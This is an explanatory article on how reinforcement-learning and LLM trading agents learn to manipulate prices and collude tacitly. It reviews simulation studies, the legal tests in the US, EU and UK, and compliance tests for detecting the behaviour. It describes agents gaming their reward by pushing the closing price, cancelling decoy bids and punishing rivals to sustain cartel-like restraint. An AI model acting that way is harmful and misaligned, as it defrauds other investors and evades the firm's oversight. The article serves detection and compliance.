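A policy that obeys every limit could still manipulate a price. Suppose it holds 100,000 shares and its reward values them at the closing price. Buying another 6,000 just before the close lifts that price by 3 cents, which adds $3,000 to the value of the holding and at most $180 to the cost of the purchase. The price falls back the next morning, but if every training episode ends at the close, the reward never includes the fall. The order and the holding are both within the limits used earlier.

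Tacit collusion takes at least two traders. Suppose two funds know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents. Both pay the price that results from their combined orders.

| | A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
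| A breaks ranks | 4,500 | 3,000 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

When both funds compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Both funds earn more if they both hold back, but each could then make an extra $225 by competing. If the situation keeps recurring and A competes, B may respond by competing too. A then loses $200 in each later round, so after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained.

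### A simulated market with two learning traders

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms would learn to restrain their trading. In each round, two informed traders know what an asset is worth and choose one of 15 order sizes. Noise traders add random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total. Another group of investors responds to the price but ignores news about the asset's value.

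The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple form of RL. Each keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

With α = 0.01, each result moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the latest evidence. The factor ρ, here 0.95, discounts future profit. A trader usually picks the size with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Each trader sees the last round's price and asset value, and the current asset value. The traders exchange no messages, and each one's reward is its own profit.

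In a market with little noise, the traders' profits averaged about 10% above the competitive level over 1,000 sessions, which is roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. Nearly all of this extra profit came from the investors who ignore news. The more the traders colluded, the less liquid the market became and the less its prices reflected what the assets were worth. Profits also exceeded the competitive level in very noisy markets, but for a different reason.

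### Punishment, or a habit of trading too little

When random orders are small, traders can tell from the last price whether somebody traded too aggressively. In the two-fund example, a fund that does this moves the price by an extra 15 cents, too much for random moves of a cent or two to explain. A trader can then respond to a suspicious price by trading aggressively too, which economists call a price-trigger strategy.

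Dou and colleagues tested for this by adding an unexpected random order after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual size had no effect. At 2.5% or more, both traders became more aggressive in the next round and then less so. The size of their reaction was similar however large the order was. When the researchers removed the last price from the traders' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. Together, these results are good evidence that the traders in this simulation used the price to monitor each other.

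In a very noisy market the traders ignored the last price, but they still traded too little because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose random orders move the price by $1 either way. An order for 4,000 shares then gains or loses $4,000 by luck, and an order for 3,000 gains or loses $3,000, while the average profits of the two sizes differ by at most $200. If good luck makes a size look better than it is, the algorithm keeps choosing it and soon corrects the estimate, but if bad luck makes it look worse, the algorithm stops choosing it and the error stays.

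Profits from larger orders vary more, so the algorithm wrongly abandons those orders more often. Both traders therefore under-react to what they know, and each gains because the other does the same. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to trade more aggressively for one round, it made money at the other's expense, and the other did not respond.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Restricting an algorithm's memory may prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it can make the learning bias worse.

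### Is anyone enforcing it?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high profits alone can't establish collusion, because a cartel also needs a way to deter cheating. They copy a running market, force one trader to deviate in the copy, and keep all the random draws the same. Any difference in the other trader's behaviour between the two markets is then a response to the forced trade.

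Their main trading test supports the learning-bias explanation. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but the others didn't punish a trader that deviated, and deviating earned an extra 23% of a round's competitive profit. Traders that counted only the current round's profit, so that future punishment couldn't deter them, traded even less. When the algorithm also updated its estimates for the orders it hadn't chosen, trading returned to about the competitive level.

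The punishment result held up less well. In a low-noise market, traders responded to a rival that deviated from the collusive strategy, but the response was statistically significant in only three of five sets of runs. Deviating still gained the rival about 1% of a round's competitive profit, whereas Dou and colleagues had found no small change of strategy that was profitable. The gain is small, so the two studies' results may be similar, but the collusion Tran and Yu found isn't self-enforcing.

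Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement. The objection is fair for the learning bias, where the traders don't even react to each other. It matters less to the investors on the other side, who face a less liquid market whatever the behavior is called.

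The clearest evidence of punishment involves execution policies. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of neural-network agents, each with 100 units to sell over ten periods. Each agent saw prices and its own past trades but not the other agent's trades, and its reward depended only on its own execution cost. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower execution costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold at an even pace.

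The researchers then forced one agent to open with a sale that would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other sold faster over the next four periods, which pushed the price down while the first agent still had units to sell. The loss outweighed the gain in all 10,000 test cases. Those cases come from only ten trained pairs, so they are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent cases would be. Price noise was also practically zero, so one agent could easily detect the other's trades.

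Published examples of learned manipulation have been harder to find than examples of learned restraint. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a 2026 study by Dou of RL traders that plan ahead in a market where other investors tend to buy after prices rise. When that tendency was strong, the RL traders converged on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them. This fits the broad definition of price manipulation, because the traders profited from a price they had pushed away from the asset's value. In a related simulation, RL traders sometimes failed to coordinate, which steadied prices. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the assumed market.

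### Would it happen among many different firms?

More competitors make restraint harder to maintain. Dou and colleagues tested groups of two to nine traders and found that larger groups generally captured a smaller share of cartel profit. A widely traded stock attracts far more than nine firms.

Those firms also use different systems. In a pricing game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two LLM agents settled into sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. When an LLM agent faced a Q-learning agent, none of the runs settled within 1,000 rounds. This suggests that results from identical agents can't be assumed to hold in a mixed market, though prices in the unsettled runs weren't necessarily competitive.

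Firms may differ less than they appear to. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data or built on the same model may make the same errors. If one vendor supplies a policy to several large funds, the simulations with identical traders become more relevant.

Learning time is another obstacle. Dou and colleagues' sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take from three years to more than 8,000. A firm could run that many rounds only in a simulator, probably against copies of its own policy. The behavior learned there may not persist when the policy trades against another firm's.

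Training against copies can also produce behavior that only looks like collusion. One of Tran and Yu's small LLM traders learned to order exactly the number shown as the asset's value. In a market with many random orders, its profits matched a cartel's, but it ignored its rival and traded the same way when alone.

The learning bias is more likely than punishment to matter in practice, because it doesn't require firms to react to each other and it grows stronger with noise. Punishment requires a price that reveals what other firms did. The size of the effect in real markets is unknown, because all these results come from simulations.

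### Intent in the US, effect in the EU and UK

The legal tests differ most on what was in somebody's mind.

| Rule | What it asks |
|---|---|
| US spoofing law for futures | Did the trader intend, when placing the order, to cancel it before it traded? |
| US securities law on manipulation | Did the trader act in order to induce others to trade, or deceive them knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly? |
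| EU and UK market abuse regulations | Did the conduct give, or was it likely to give, a false or misleading signal, or secure an artificial price? |
| US competition law on cartels | Did the firms agree to restrain competition? |

Under the EU and UK regulations, a firm can commit market manipulation without intending to. It can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal prosecutions in the EU and UK still depend on the person's state of mind.

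A US case shows why intent is hard to establish for learned policies. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the futures spoofing law. Computer programs made the trades, but the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy. If a policy learned the same pattern, there would be no such instruction to find. Investigators would have to look at who chose the reward, what the tests showed, and who kept the policy running.

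Suppose a validator tells a manager in March that the policy cancels nearly all its large bids just after it has sold, and the manager leaves it running because it is profitable. A US prosecutor would struggle to show that anybody intended to mislead the market before that warning. After it, the manager knows what the orders do and chooses to keep sending them.

Whether that amounts to spoofing is unsettled. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures, says recklessness isn't enough to violate the spoofing law. A manager warned only vaguely about "unusual cancellations" would therefore have a better defence than one given a description of the pattern. Recklessness can be enough under other US rules against fraud and manipulation. In the EU and UK, the firm might have broken the rules before March, and ignoring the warning would make its position worse.

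Tacit collusion is harder to challenge under any of these laws, so it can harm other investors and still be lawful. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the traders in their study had neither. EU competition law also requires some form of coordination between firms. An effect-based test of market abuse may not help either, because a fund that buys 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 has sent a genuine order.

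### What compliance staff can test

Staff can look for the patterns without establishing intent. Each pattern has innocent explanations, so staff should investigate an alert before concluding that the policy abused the market.

| What to compare | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations by order size, and before and after trades on the other side | Large bids vanish just after the policy sells | The price moved and the bids were out of date |
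| Order size before and after a cancellation | Bids average 9,000 shares while a sale is waiting and 600 once it is done | The policy was trading for two clients |
| Profit with and without the price move the firm caused | Most of the profit depends on that move | A large order was bound to move the price |
| The policy's orders before and after a rival trades harder | The policy becomes aggressive in a way that costs the rival money | The rival's trade revealed useful news |

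**Cancellations.** A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of abuse, since market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change. Differences between a policy's own orders are more informative. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. Staff can also replay the same situation with and without shares for the policy to sell. If the large bids appear only when there are shares to sell, they probably aren't meant to be filled.

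**Profit from the firm's own price moves.** In the closing-price example, the firm can estimate its profit from moving the price by multiplying its 100,000 shares by the 3 cents its purchase added. Testing whether the price later falls back by 3 cents would take about 6,900 days if a $50 share typically moves by $1 a day, using the same error rates as the earlier profit test. It is quicker to replay the same close with different holdings. If the policy buys more when it already holds 100,000 shares than when it holds none, that difference needs an explanation.

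**Responses to rivals.** A firm can use Tran and Yu's method in its own simulator. It runs two copies of the market with the same random draws, makes a rival buy 4,500 shares instead of 3,000 in one of them, and compares what its policy does next in each. It should repeat the test with several kinds of rival, including simple schedules and other learned policies. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated rivals behave like real ones.

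Tran and Yu also recommend training a comparison policy that counts only the current period's profit, so the threat of a later response can't be what limits its trading. If it trades just as little as the real policy, the likely cause is a bias or a fixed habit. They also suggest changing the scale of the market. In their trading game, doubling the volume of random orders should double the traders' own orders, so a policy that barely changes its orders is probably following a fixed rule.

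Profit reports can't replace these tests. Tran and Yu trained some policies in a pricing game against a rival that copied their prices, and others against a rival that cheated. When the policies were then paired with copies of themselves, both groups earned the same cartel-level profits. The policies trained against the copying rival ignored a price cut, so cutting was profitable. Those trained against the cheating rival matched the cut, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

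### Before launch and after trading

A review of the reward can find faults before they harm anyone. For the examples above, the reviewer would ask whether the policy can move the price used to value its holdings, whether the episode ends before that price can fall back, and whether cancelling orders is free. The reviewer should also ask what the reward leaves out. Fixing one term may not be enough, because a policy charged for cancelling orders could learn to amend them instead. Aldridge and Krawciw cite theoretical work showing that most rewards that stand in for a designer's true aim can in principle be exploited.

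A policy trained on an acceptable reward can still abuse the market. The traders in Dou and colleagues' simulation maximised their own profit, and those in Koulouris and Campajola's minimised their own cost, and most reviewers would approve both rewards. Aldridge and Krawciw make the same point about coordination that nobody asked for, which a review of intent would miss.

Surveillance after trading covers the policy's real orders, including its dealings with traders the simulator left out. EU and UK rules require firms to look for and report suspicious orders, and RTS 6 requires automated surveillance. Surveillance can catch a spoofing pattern that no reviewer foresaw, but only after other traders have lost money. It is also poor at finding restraint, because an order for 3,000 shares that could have been for 4,000 triggers no alert. Forced-deviation tests before launch are better at finding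 restraint. If it develops later, the two-sided drift alarm may detect the weaker response.

The FCA's review of ten trading firms found that some gave more thought to conduct risks in surveillance than in testing. At some firms, a few people handled a large volume of market-abuse alerts, while better-run firms rechecked random samples of closed alerts. If staff block a suspicious pattern without changing the learned policy's reward or simulator, the next retraining can produce it again in a slightly different form. The people who investigate alerts therefore need a way to send confirmed cases to whoever maintains the reward, and each case should join the library of situations that every new version has to pass.
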